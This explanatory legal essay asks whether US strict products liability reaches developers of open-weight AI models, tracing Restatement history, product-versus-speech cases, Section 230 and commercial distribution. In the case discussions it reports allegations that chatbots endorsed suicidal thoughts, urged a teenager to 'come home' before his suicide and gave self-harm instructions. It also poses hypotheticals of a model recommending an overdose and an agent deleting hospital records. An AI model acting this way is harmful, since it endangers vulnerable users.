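# Can strict products liability reach developers of freely downloadable AI models?

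## What an open-weight release is and what a strict liability claim must prove

Under strict products liability, which is in force in most US states, a business that sells or distributes a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if the business was careful. A negligence claim, which is older and more general, requires proof that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Courts developed the strict rule in cases about products such as bottles, power tools and cars, which companies made and sold ready to use. The developer of an open-weight AI model instead publishes it as a set of files, usually for free, and anyone who downloads the files can run the model, alter it and publish the altered version. Whether strict liability covers that developer, or the people who retrain and republish the model, depends on how several older legal tests apply to this arrangement.

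### How a release works

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. In the function y = 3x + 1, the numbers 3 and 1 determine y for any given x. A large language model has billions of such numbers, called weights, arranged in successive grids. Software converts the user's words into numbers, multiplies them by each grid in turn and converts the result back into words. Developers discover the weights through training instead of choosing them. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes training as an automated trial-and-error search for weights that fit the patterns in an enormous body of text.

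Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers fine-tune their own models to make them useful and to teach them to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again, either for a specialised job or to remove the refusals. This produces a new set of weights and leaves the original base model unchanged.

A developer releases a model openly by uploading its weight files to an online host, such as GitHub or Hugging Face, with a licence setting the terms for using, changing and republishing them. People then download the files to their own computers or to rented servers. Many call this an "open-source" release, but "open-weight" is more exact because a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data private.

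Software licences commonly supply the software "as is" and disclaim all liability. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical goods in the mid-twentieth century, but that disclaimers for software have mostly held. But a licence is an agreement between the developer and whoever accepts it, and a person later injured by the software may never have seen it.

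The usual alternative is to keep the weights on servers the developer controls and offer access to the model through a website or programming interface. The developer can then log and review what users ask, check their age or profession, suspend accounts, and correct the model for everyone at once. Outside firms can often fine-tune a copy through the interface, but the developer can revoke access to that copy too. Ramakrishnan considers these protections substantial, though "decidedly imperfect" because users find ways around them.

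A developer that releases a model's weights openly gives all of this up. It cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. Deleting the files from the host stops new downloads from that page, but every existing copy still works. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it. Testing before release only partly makes up for the loss, because people often discover the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities afterward. But open release also lets researchers outside the big companies inspect the weights directly, which much safety research requires, and it lets more firms compete.

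### From exploding bottles to the Third Restatement

For much of the nineteenth century, an injured person could sue a manufacturer only if the two had a contract. New York's highest court abandoned that limit for negligence claims in 1916, in a case about a Buick. The injured person still had to prove carelessness inside the manufacturer's factory.

The Supreme Court of California's decision in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944) illustrates this difficulty. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand and cut it deeply. She could not identify a specific careless act. The majority upheld her verdict, holding that the jury could infer negligence from the explosion itself because sound bottles do not ordinarily explode when handled carefully.

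Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but objected to the court's reasoning. If juries could find negligence whatever the bottler showed about its precautions, he wrote, the court was already imposing liability without negligence and should do so openly. His reasons for strict liability have shaped the subject ever since. A manufacturer can anticipate and guard against some hazards that the public cannot. It can also insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers, whereas a single injury may ruin the person who suffers it. And the injured person knows too little about the manufacturing process to contest the manufacturer's account of it. Traynor also set a limit, which was that a manufacturer should answer only for injuries that the claimant can trace to the product "as it reached the market". Both his reasoning and this limit are hard to apply to open-weight models.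 A developer who charges nothing cannot include the cost of insurance in the price, and a model that strangers have retrained is no longer quite the product the developer released.

Nineteen years later, Traynor wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court of California in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). A piece of wood had flown out of a home power tool and struck William Greenman on the forehead. His experts blamed weak set screws and testified that better ways of fastening the parts would have prevented the accident. The court held a manufacturer strictly liable when it places an article on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in the article injures someone. Greenman's wife had bought the tool and given it to him for Christmas, and the court refused to let his rights depend on the details of the sale.

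The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes summaries of US common law called Restatements, included the rule in its Second Restatement of Torts in 1965 as section 402A. The section, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, makes a seller liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". The seller must be in the business of selling such products, and the product must reach the user without substantial change. If these conditions are met, the seller is liable even if it took care and even if the user bought nothing from it. Almost every state adopted the section within a few years, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024), a survey of the law in all fifty states and the District of Columbia.

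In 1998 the Institute published a Third Restatement devoted to products. Section 1 applies to anyone in "the business of selling or otherwise distributing products", and makes them liable when a defect in a product they supplied injures a person or damages property. The words "or otherwise distributing" matter for software that people give away. The Institute says the new text supersedes section 402A, but a Restatement isn't binding until a state's courts or legislature adopt it, and many states still use the older section or their own statute.

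A few states have no strict products liability rule. The chapter *Products Liability* lists Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Products Liability Issues* reports that Delaware does not apply strict liability to sales but does apply it to leases and to some goods supplied for promotion. A free copy of a model might therefore carry stricter liability in Delaware than a sold one.

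### Three kinds of defect

Section 402A used one word, "defective", for everything. The Third Restatement divides defects into three kinds.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of thousands. A design defect is a danger built into every copy that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided. A product has a warning defect if it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk and is not reasonably safe without them.

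Whether a flaw counts as a manufacturing defect or a design defect can decide a case. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas jury had awarded $215,380 to a man who said that the rear axle assembly of his new truck came apart and made him crash. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that a manufacturing defect must be a deviation from Ford's specifications. The court reasoned that without that instruction, jurors might have blamed the design itself, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative. The ruling binds only Texas courts, though the Third Restatement takes the same approach.

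Liability is strict in the full sense only for manufacturing defects. The jury compares the product that caused the injury with the product the company meant to make, and the company's precautions don't matter. That comparison doesn't work for a design claim, because the claimant is challenging the design itself and every unit matches it. Courts therefore needed another standard. The test in Section 402A was based on what an ordinary consumer would expect. Many courts found that too vague for complicated products and turned to a "risk-utility" test, in which the jury weighs a design's dangers against its benefits.

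That weighing is close to the ordinary test for carelessness. The judge Learned Hand put the negligence test as a formula in 1947: a person is negligent who omits a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. Suppose that a safeguard costing $100,000 would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $20 million injury. The expected loss is $200,000, so leaving the safeguard out is negligent. A California jury deciding a risk-utility claim considers the gravity of the harm, its likelihood, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design, which are much the same quantities under other names. As Clune reports, the drafters of the Third Restatement freely admitted the return to Hand's formula. Warning claims have gone the same way, since the jury decides whether the warnings were reasonable.

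Clune and the law professor Catherine Sharkey agree that courts have moved toward risk-utility, but they differ on how widely courts require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design. Clune finds that sixteen jurisdictions, a large minority, use risk-utility with that requirement, and that only seven states keep the classic consumer test. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) writes that a majority of courts apply some form of risk-utility, while few have adopted the strict alternative-design requirement.

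Liability is still partly strict in design cases. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the harm, the defendant has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. More important for a product that several parties helped make, section 2 of the Third Restatement takes account of a safer design that "a predecessor in the commercial chain of distribution" could have adopted, so a seller who took every care can be liable for someone else's bad design. The Supreme Court of California had already said in *Vandermark v. Ford*, soon after *Greenman*, that strict liability covers "defects regardless of their source". Some states now limit this liability for sellers who are not manufacturers.

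### What the injured person must prove

A claimant suing under section 1 has to establish the following against each defendant separately:

1. The thing that caused the injury is a product. Courts disagree about whether software, and so a model, can be one.
2. The defendant supplied it commercially, that is, in the course of a business of selling or distributing. Free supply can sometimes qualify.
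3. It was defective when it left that defendant's hands. Under section 402A it must also have reached the user without substantial change.
4. The defect caused an injury for which the law gives compensation, which means harm to a person or to property. Lost money alone ordinarily falls outside the rule.

The third element makes the release date unusually important for open weights. A developer who runs a model on its own servers keeps supplying it and can keep correcting it. A developer who releases open weights loses control of the files once it uploads them, and the upload date is the natural date at which to judge the condition of what it supplied.

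Several people or companies may stand between a developer and an injury. In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a free base model through a host. A hobbyist downloads it, fine-tunes it to answer medical questions and uploads the variant to the same host, also free. A start-up downloads the variant, runs it on rented servers and builds an app that patients pay to use. One patient asks the app how much of a prescribed medicine to take. The app recommends too high a dose, and the patient takes it and is badly hurt. The developer has never heard of the hobbyist, the start-up or the patient. Nobody yet knows whether the error came from the base model, the hobbyist's data or the way the start-up built the app.

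The start-up is the easiest of the four to hold liable because it charges for what it supplies, and under the rule about predecessors it may be liable for a flaw it inherited. But start-ups often have little money, so the patient's lawyers will want to know whether they can also hold the earlier suppliers liable, whether that is the hobbyist, the host or the developer.

### Negligence without a sale

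If the strict liability claim fails, the patient may still sue in negligence. A person ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care whenever their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, whether or not they sold or distributed anything. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a teenager who downloads an openly released model, which induces self-harm because the developer did not test it properly. He thinks that if the developer had no commercial motive for the release, products liability almost certainly does not apply, but negligence does unless a court makes an exception for policy reasons.

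Some lawyers expect most cases to be decided on negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the news site Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that judges will probably not hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least where they regard the technology as useful to society. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has few settled norms of reasonable practice. In the example, the patient would need to prove that a reasonable developer would have tested the base model for dangerous medical answers, and that such testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have added a safeguard or withheld the weights.

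Claimants in many states can plead strict liability and negligence together. If the strict liability claim fails because a model is not a product, or because the developer did not distribute it commercially, the negligence claim is unaffected. But if it fails because the jury finds no defect in the design, the negligence claim may fail too. In a 1998 case about a General Motors vehicle, a California appeal court reasoned that the company could not have been negligent if the design was not defective.

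## Is a model a product, or is it information and speech?

Section 402A of the Second Restatement gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the word. Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as real property and electricity, also count if the way people distribute and use them is "sufficiently analogous" to the way they distribute and use tangible property. Services do not count, even when a business charges for them.

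The definition does not mention software, so a court has to judge how close the analogy is. Courts disagree even about electricity, which a California appeal court has treated as a product but a Missouri appeal court has not. New Jersey's statute does not define "product", so a federal appeals court turned to section 19 in *Rodgers v. Christie*, a case about risk-scoring software, according to the American Law Institute's *Third Circuit Turns to Restatement 3rd of Torts in Products Liability Claim* (2020). The European Union's revised directive avoids the problem by listing software as a product.

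An AI developer in the United States can dispute that its model is a product on two grounds. It can argue that it provides a service, or that the model's output is information, which strict liability ordinarily does not cover. Many courts combine these arguments, but the two have different histories and affect open-weight models differently.

### Charts and mushroom guides

The argument that a model is information comes from cases about printed material. Jeppesen published charts that show pilots how to approach an airport on instruments. An airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas in 1964, and the airline's insurer blamed one of them. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings of the same size, although the first covered fifteen miles and the second only three. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed that the chart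 was a defective product. Its words and figures were correct, but the drawings, which were supposed to let a pilot take in those figures at a glance, were misleading.

Ten years later the same court decided *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick and eat wild mushrooms. Applying California law, the court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly because it worried that strict liability would deter people from sharing ideas and theories. It compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested in passing that software might count as a product, like the chart, if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

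The claimants in *Winter* also lost their negligence claim, because the court found that a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books. Putnam, the publisher, had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia. A developer that trains a model is less able to rely on this reasoning, though a host that only stores other people's models might try.

The Third Restatement sides with *Winter* on books. Its comment on section 19 is less supportive of the chart cases, and suggests that courts should treat false information in a chart as a misrepresentation instead of a product defect. Other courts, both before and after *Winter*, have reasoned the same way about video games, films and the game Dungeons & Dragons, when claimants said that the content had led somebody to violence or suicide. These courts distinguished the physical object from the ideas in it. If the glue in a book's binding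 poisons a reader, the reader can sue over a defective product, but not if the harm comes from believing the text.

### Social media and ride-hailing apps

An app is harder to divide into container and ideas. In October 2023 a trial judge in Los Angeles dismissed the product claims in a large group of lawsuits by young people against the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to Morgan Mitruka, who criticises the ruling in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the judge held that a platform is a service because nobody can touch it, and wrote that making product law fit would be like forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". The judge also thought that people use social media too differently for a jury to apply either of California's tests for a defective design.

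The judge let the negligence claims continue. In March 2026, without considering a product claim, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users.

In 2023, a federal judge in northern California who was handling similar lawsuits declined to decide whether a whole platform is a product and instead considered the disputed features one at a time. The claimants had challenged endless feeds, notifications, default settings that encouraged compulsive use, and the lack of age checks, according to Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*. The judge concluded that some of the alleged defects, including weak parental controls, missing limits on session length and filters that alter a user's appearance, were similar enough to features of physical goods for product claims to proceed. Under this approach, a claimant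 can establish that one feature counts as a product while the status of the rest of the platform remains undecided.

Neither ruling binds other courts, and even judges in the same courthouse have disagreed. In 2024 another Los Angeles judge allowed product claims against Snap over the deaths of minors who had used Snapchat to buy the fentanyl that killed them. According to SCOCAblog, that judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and thought it was too early to settle the question without evidence.

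The leading appellate decision, *Ameer v. Lyft* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 2025), concerns a ride-hailing app. Andrew Ameer was driving for Lyft in St. Louis in 2020 when a passenger shot him dead in an attempted carjacking. The passenger had ordered the ride using a false name and an anonymous form of payment. Ameer's mother alleged that Lyft required identification from such passengers in other states but not in Missouri. The trial court dismissed her claims because it did not consider the app a product. The Court of Appeals reversed, with one of the three judges dissenting in part.

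The majority required that the app have "sufficient similarities to a tangible product" and that the death result from a defect in the app itself rather than a problem with Lyft's services or business model. On the first requirement, the court relied on the facts that Lyft designed the app, put it into general circulation, profited from it and was best placed to control the risks of its design. The missing identity checks were enough for the second. The decision binds trial courts in Missouri, but it established only that the mother could pursue her claim.

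The Missouri court found that courts elsewhere were split on whether the Lyft or Uber app is a product. Federal judges applying Kansas, California and Texas law had treated it as one, while state trial judges in Illinois and California had not. Two judges in one Florida county disagreed about the Lyft app within about a month of each other.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025 a court applied this reasoning to a chatbot built on a large language model. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and professionals such as therapists. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. He had fallen in love with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from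 *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after their last exchange, in which the chatbot urged him to "come home".

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard, so she had to assume the allegations were true. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, she accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or information as products. She then separated the allegations about content, such as the chatbots' sexual messages and remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms, including stammering and a display suggesting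 that they were typing.

Conway held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. In her view, the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible, so those conversations did not defeat the claim. She also let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged component supplier.

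The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between design and ideas "completely nonsensical". He argues that nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does, and this app produces words. He also regards an app's design as part of its maker's expression. Goldman further argues that the lack of an age check can never be a defect because the Constitution forbids governments to require such checks online. That argument is weaker now, because a month after Conway's ruling the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

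Conway's ruling is well known but has limited authority. Other judges don't have to follow it, and no appeal court reviewed its reasoning. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and in July 2025 the defendants were refused permission to appeal, according to *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026). *The Warning Label* (scenarica) reports that the parties then settled as part of a set of agreements covering cases in four states, so no jury heard the evidence.

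### The cases against OpenAI

The lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT may take the matter further. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. On February 3, 2026, a Superior Court judge brought their lawsuit together with eleven others in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The claimants in the twelve cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

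The name of the combined proceeding reflects what the claimants allege. The order settles which court will manage the cases but doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a separate wrongful death suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, or to pause it while the state cases went ahead. The Daily Journal, in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), reports that both the federal and state claimants plead strict liability. State and federal judges in California could therefore reach different answers, as they did about social media.

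OpenAI was still contesting the product label in October 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private claimants in one week that month.

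All of these cases concern chatbots that companies run for their users. A court deciding a case about open weights will have to adapt the reasoning in these cases to a downloadable file.

### The app, the answer and the weight file

In the earlier example, a patient took an overdose recommended by a start-up's medical app, which ran a hobbyist's variant of a free base model. The patient's lawyers could describe the defective product as the app, the answer that recommended the dose, or the file of weights. Their choice will affect both whether there is a product and whom they can sue for it.

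The app fits the existing rulings best. The start-up designed it, supplies the same version to every patient and profits from it. If the app did not compare doses with a standard reference table or pass risky questions to a pharmacist, those omissions resemble the missing identity check in *Ameer* and the missing age check in *Garcia*. A court that followed the Los Angeles social media ruling would still call the app a service.

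The model's answer alone is unlikely to count as a product. A patient who complains that the recommended dose was wrong is in much the same position as the mushroom hunters who complained that their guide was wrong. The answer was also generated once, for one person, so it lacks the mass production that Traynor used to justify strict liability. A dose resembles an entry on a chart in that both are technical figures people follow without debate, but the chart in *Jeppesen* had correct figures and a faulty drawing.

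A better plan for a plaintiff is to blame the software that produced the answer. In *Hardin v. PDX* (2014), a woman who suffered a severe reaction to a drug said that the information sheet from her pharmacy had left out a warning. PDX supplied the software that pharmacies used to print these sheets. A California appeal court let her proceed on the theory that the software was the defective product, but it was ruling on an early motion and did not establish that PDX was liable. SCOCAblog cites the case for the distinction between a defective program and the information it produces.

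Compared with the app in *Garcia*, the weight file is more like a product in one respect and less like one in another.

An open-weight model is closer to a product than Character Technologies' model because it looks less like a service. Character Technologies kept its model on its own servers and dealt with each user continuously. The developer of an open-weight model supplies identical copies of a finished file, which downloaders possess and can keep. When the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991) that software could be "goods" under the law of sales, it compared a program on a disk to music on a compact disc. Weights on a hard drive are similar. The Los Angeles judge's point about personalised services also has less force, because every downloader receives the same weights.

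A weight file is further from a product because it lacks most of the features that persuaded Conway. It has no sign-up page to ask a user's age, no button for reporting a problem and no settings menu. Of the design choices she listed, only the human mannerisms could plainly be in a model's weights, since a developer can train a model to talk that way. A developer can also train a model to avoid indecent material, but a switch that lets each user exclude it normally belongs to the app. A claim about a bare file will therefore usually be about the model's tendency to give certain answers, such as excessive doses. Goldman's objection is stronger here than in *Garcia*, because the only practical way to show that tendency is to collect the answers.

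Still, a weight file is more like the compass than the book about compasses, because its numbers are meaningless to a person until a computer runs them. A claimant could ask the model ten thousand dosing questions and show that it gave dangerous answers to three hundred of them. That 3 per cent failure rate would be evidence of how a mechanism performs, as test firings are for a gun, and the claimant would not need to treat any single answer as a product. This is the argument most likely to succeed for a weight file, and it follows *Winter*'s suggestion about software. But that suggestion was not part of the court's decision, and none of the app and chatbot rulings described above applied it to a file of weights.

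The closest comparison may be computer files for printing a gun. Mannion (2020), in a note in the *Rutgers University Law Review*, examines whether Defense Distributed, which published the files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator, could face a product claim under the Third Restatement. In both cases a stranger downloads a free file and uses their own machine to turn it into something dangerous. The pistol's designer is more exposed to a product claim, because the pistol that injures someone is a solid object and clearly a product. A language model produces text, so a claimant must overcome *Winter* to hold its developer strictly liable.

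Some scholars doubt that the product label is useful. Ramakrishnan considers the status of AI models unsettled. He thinks that calling them products may be defensible but would draw jurors' attention to the finished model and away from how the developer made, tested and safeguarded it. His concern seems especially apt for weights, because jurors can learn little by examining billions of numbers but may learn a good deal from the developer's test records.

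### The First Amendment

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and since 1964 the Supreme Court has applied it to awards of damages as well as to statutes. It is a stronger defence for a developer than arguing that a model is not a product. An injured person can still sue in negligence if a model is not a product, but that claim may also fail if the Constitution protects the words that caused the injury.

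Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia*. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company as writing that courts "have consistently applied the First Amendment" to dismiss negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, which let it avoid saying who the speaker was. Goldman thinks this choice weakened its case.

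Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained what made it similarly expressive. She drew on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 social media case. Barrett had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company relies on a language model to determine which posts are hateful. Conway thought the chatbot's output looked more like that example than like an algorithm carrying out its owner's editorial policy.

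Conway's hesitation about speech has attracted more criticism than her ruling on products. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman considers it obvious that words strung together are speech, whoever the speaker is. He also notes that she did not discuss *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal judge in Illinois had relied on the First Amendment to reject claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The critics have a good point about listeners' rights, which the Supreme Court has long recognised, because readers can have an interest in receiving a text that no human composed. But Conway left the issue open for a later stage, and the case settled before she returned to it. The Florida State University cases may now force another judge to decide it. In one of them, a widow has told the court that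 the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The developer of an open-weight model can also argue that publishing the file is itself speech. This version of the defence rests on cases about computer code. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software, and two academics who wanted to publish their programs sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, is expression. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

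The most useful case for a claimant is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against publishing it. The order targeted what the program did when run, and the court gave the government more room to regulate that function than the ideas in the code.

Weights have a weaker claim to protection than the code in these cases, because programmers don't write them and nobody can follow an argument by reading them. The panel in *Bernstein* limited its reasoning to source code and did not extend it to a program's machine-readable form. A developer could answer that researchers study published weights and that releasing them contributes to science. That argument would help against a law banning publication, but it would help less against a patient seeking compensation for what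 the model did when it ran.

But *Corley* does not settle the question, because the DVD program's function was to unlock a disc, while a language model's function is to produce words. A court that penalises a developer for that function may be penalising speech. The defence based on the file therefore depends largely on the issue that Conway postponed. A claimant has an easier case if the model did something other than produce words, such as deleting a hospital's records while running as an agent.

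### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, bars treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually cannot sue a website over what its users post. The statute overrides state tort law, so it can block a claim even if a state court has decided that the thing in question is a product.

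Section 230 gives little help to a company whose model composes the harmful text, because it withholds protection from anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The sentence recommending the dose was new and no third party supplied it, which would undercut any argument a start-up could make that its model only repackages what other people wrote on the internet. At the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection. His remark was tentative, and the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

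The defence is also hard to reconcile with a First Amendment defence. A company that calls a chatbot's answer its own protected expression in effect admits that nobody else provided it. Character Technologies avoided that admission by relying on its users' right to listen.

The original developer is in no better position than the start-up. It created the base weights, so a claim about those weights concerns its own material. The hobbyist who fine-tuned the model is at least partly responsible for the variant. Either the developer or the hobbyist might invoke the statute if the other's contribution alone caused the overdose, but would have to show whose training produced the error.

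The host has the best case for protection under Section 230, because a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub runs an interactive computer service and other people supply the models on it. It is less clear whether a product claim treats the host as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the parents of the teenagers who died were suing Snap as the filter's designer rather than as the publisher of anyone's messages. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeal court held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon from strict liability for a laptop battery that a third party had sold through its site, because the claim depended on Amazon's part in supplying the battery, not on the text of the listing.

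A patient suing a host would rely on *Bolger*. But Amazon could be liable for the battery without being liable for the listing. With an open-weight model, the patient claims that the information a third party uploaded is itself defective. The host could avoid liability only by checking what people upload and refusing some of it, which is what a publisher does. Section 230 will probably protect a host that only stores a model and lets people download it. A host that also runs the model for paying customers is doing what the start-up does, and has much the same exposure to liability.

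## Does giving a model away count as commercial distribution?

A patient who persuades a court that a weight file is a product must still show that the defendant supplied it commercially. Developers of open-weight models usually charge nothing for the files, so they can argue that the supply was not commercial, and this defence works for some of them.

### Samples, test drives and leases

Under section 20 of the Third Restatement, a seller transfers ownership of a product "in a commercial context". A business "otherwise distributes" a product if it provides the product in a commercial transaction other than a sale, such as a lease. Distributors also include those who provide products to promote either the use of those products or "some other commercial activity", which covers many businesses that give things away.

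The rule about giveaways is older than the Third Restatement. In 1965 a salesman gave a free sample of permanent-wave lotion to Ellen McKisson, who owned a beauty shop in Texas. After an employee used it on her, some of her hair fell out and her eyes swelled shut. Her husband sued the distributor, and in *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates, Inc.* (1967) the Supreme Court of Texas reinstated an award of $1,000. It held that a business that gives out a sample as advertising, hoping to profit from "future sales", is strictly liable just as a seller would be.

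In that case, the jury had found that using the lotion on McKisson's bleached hair was careless, because a sensible beautician would have known better. The court accepted that this finding would defeat a negligence claim, but held that it did not defeat a strict liability claim.

In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), the Supreme Court of California extended strict liability from sellers to lessors and bailors, who hand goods over temporarily without selling them. Under the Third Restatement's commentary, a business that lends goods as an integral part of its sales or marketing is strictly liable even if it doesn't charge separately for the loan. This covers a dealer who lends a car for a test drive, but not a grocer who provides shopping carts, because the carts are only a convenience for customers.

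A developer that publishes weights to attract business is more like the lotion distributor than the grocer, but the comparison isn't exact. The distributor hoped that McKisson would buy more of the same lotion. A developer may want to sell something different, such as computing power, possibly to people who never download the model. Section 20 seems to cover this, since the "other commercial activity" need not involve the same product or customer. The Texas rule doesn't reach as far if a court reads it narrowly.

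### The bail algorithm

Developers who deny any commercial purpose can cite *Rodgers v. Christie*, in which a federal appeals court applied section 19 to a risk-scoring tool. In January 2017 New Jersey moved away from cash bail. Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial now had to consider a score estimating the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit another crime. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, had developed the scoring method, which uses nine factors from court records.

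In April 2017 police arrested Jules Black for possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. According to the complaint, a court released him the next day because his score was low, and three days later he murdered Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother, June, sued the foundation under New Jersey's products liability statute. She argued, among other things, that the method was defective because it did not count firearm possession as a sign of risk.

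The federal trial court in New Jersey dismissed *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* in June 2019. It reasoned that the scoring method was information and guidance, which the First Amendment protects as speech. It also stated, without giving reasons, that the foundation had not distributed the method commercially.

The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed on both points in March 2020. *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020) explains the lack of commercial distribution in one sentence, which describes the method as an objective risk-assessment instrument for pretrial services programmes to use. The court added that Rodgers had not tried to challenge the trial court on this point and had therefore forfeited it.

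A developer can cite the decision, but it is weak authority. The opinion states that it is not binding precedent, and the court was only predicting how New Jersey's highest court would rule. Nobody argued the other side of the commercial question. The court's one-sentence explanation is also unconvincing, because a product designed for public bodies can still be commercial, like the radios and cars that companies sell to police forces.

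The facts of the case help some developers more than the reasoning does. Neither opinion mentions a paid service that the foundation hoped to promote. A university or charity that publishes a model and has nothing to sell is in a similar position, unlike a company whose paid business gains from the release.

*Rodgers* also shows that a claimant can lose other claims along with the strict liability claim. New Jersey's statute is the exclusive remedy for harm that a product causes, whatever the legal theory. June Rodgers did not dispute that her other claims depended on her product claim, so they failed with it. A New Jersey claimant suing over an open-weight model would do better to plead negligence separately, arguing that the statute cannot displace a negligence claim about something that is not a product.

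### The developer's motive

Ramakrishnan thinks the answer depends on why the developer published the model. His example is a company that does so to "commoditize the complement". A complement is something people use with what a company sells, as they use printers with ink. Cheap printers increase demand for ink, and free models can increase demand for chips or rented servers. He considers it "arguable (if not entirely clear)" that such a release is a commercial distribution. If the developer had no such motive, he thinks it almost certainly is not. The European Union's directive also separates commercial from non-commercial supply, though it has its own test.

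A company may have other business reasons to give a model away. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Unbundling AI Openness* (2025) that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power. For example, a free model might take customers from a smaller rival that charges for a similar one. Whether such a release counts as commercial distribution under section 20 depends on how closely the court connects it to something the company sells.

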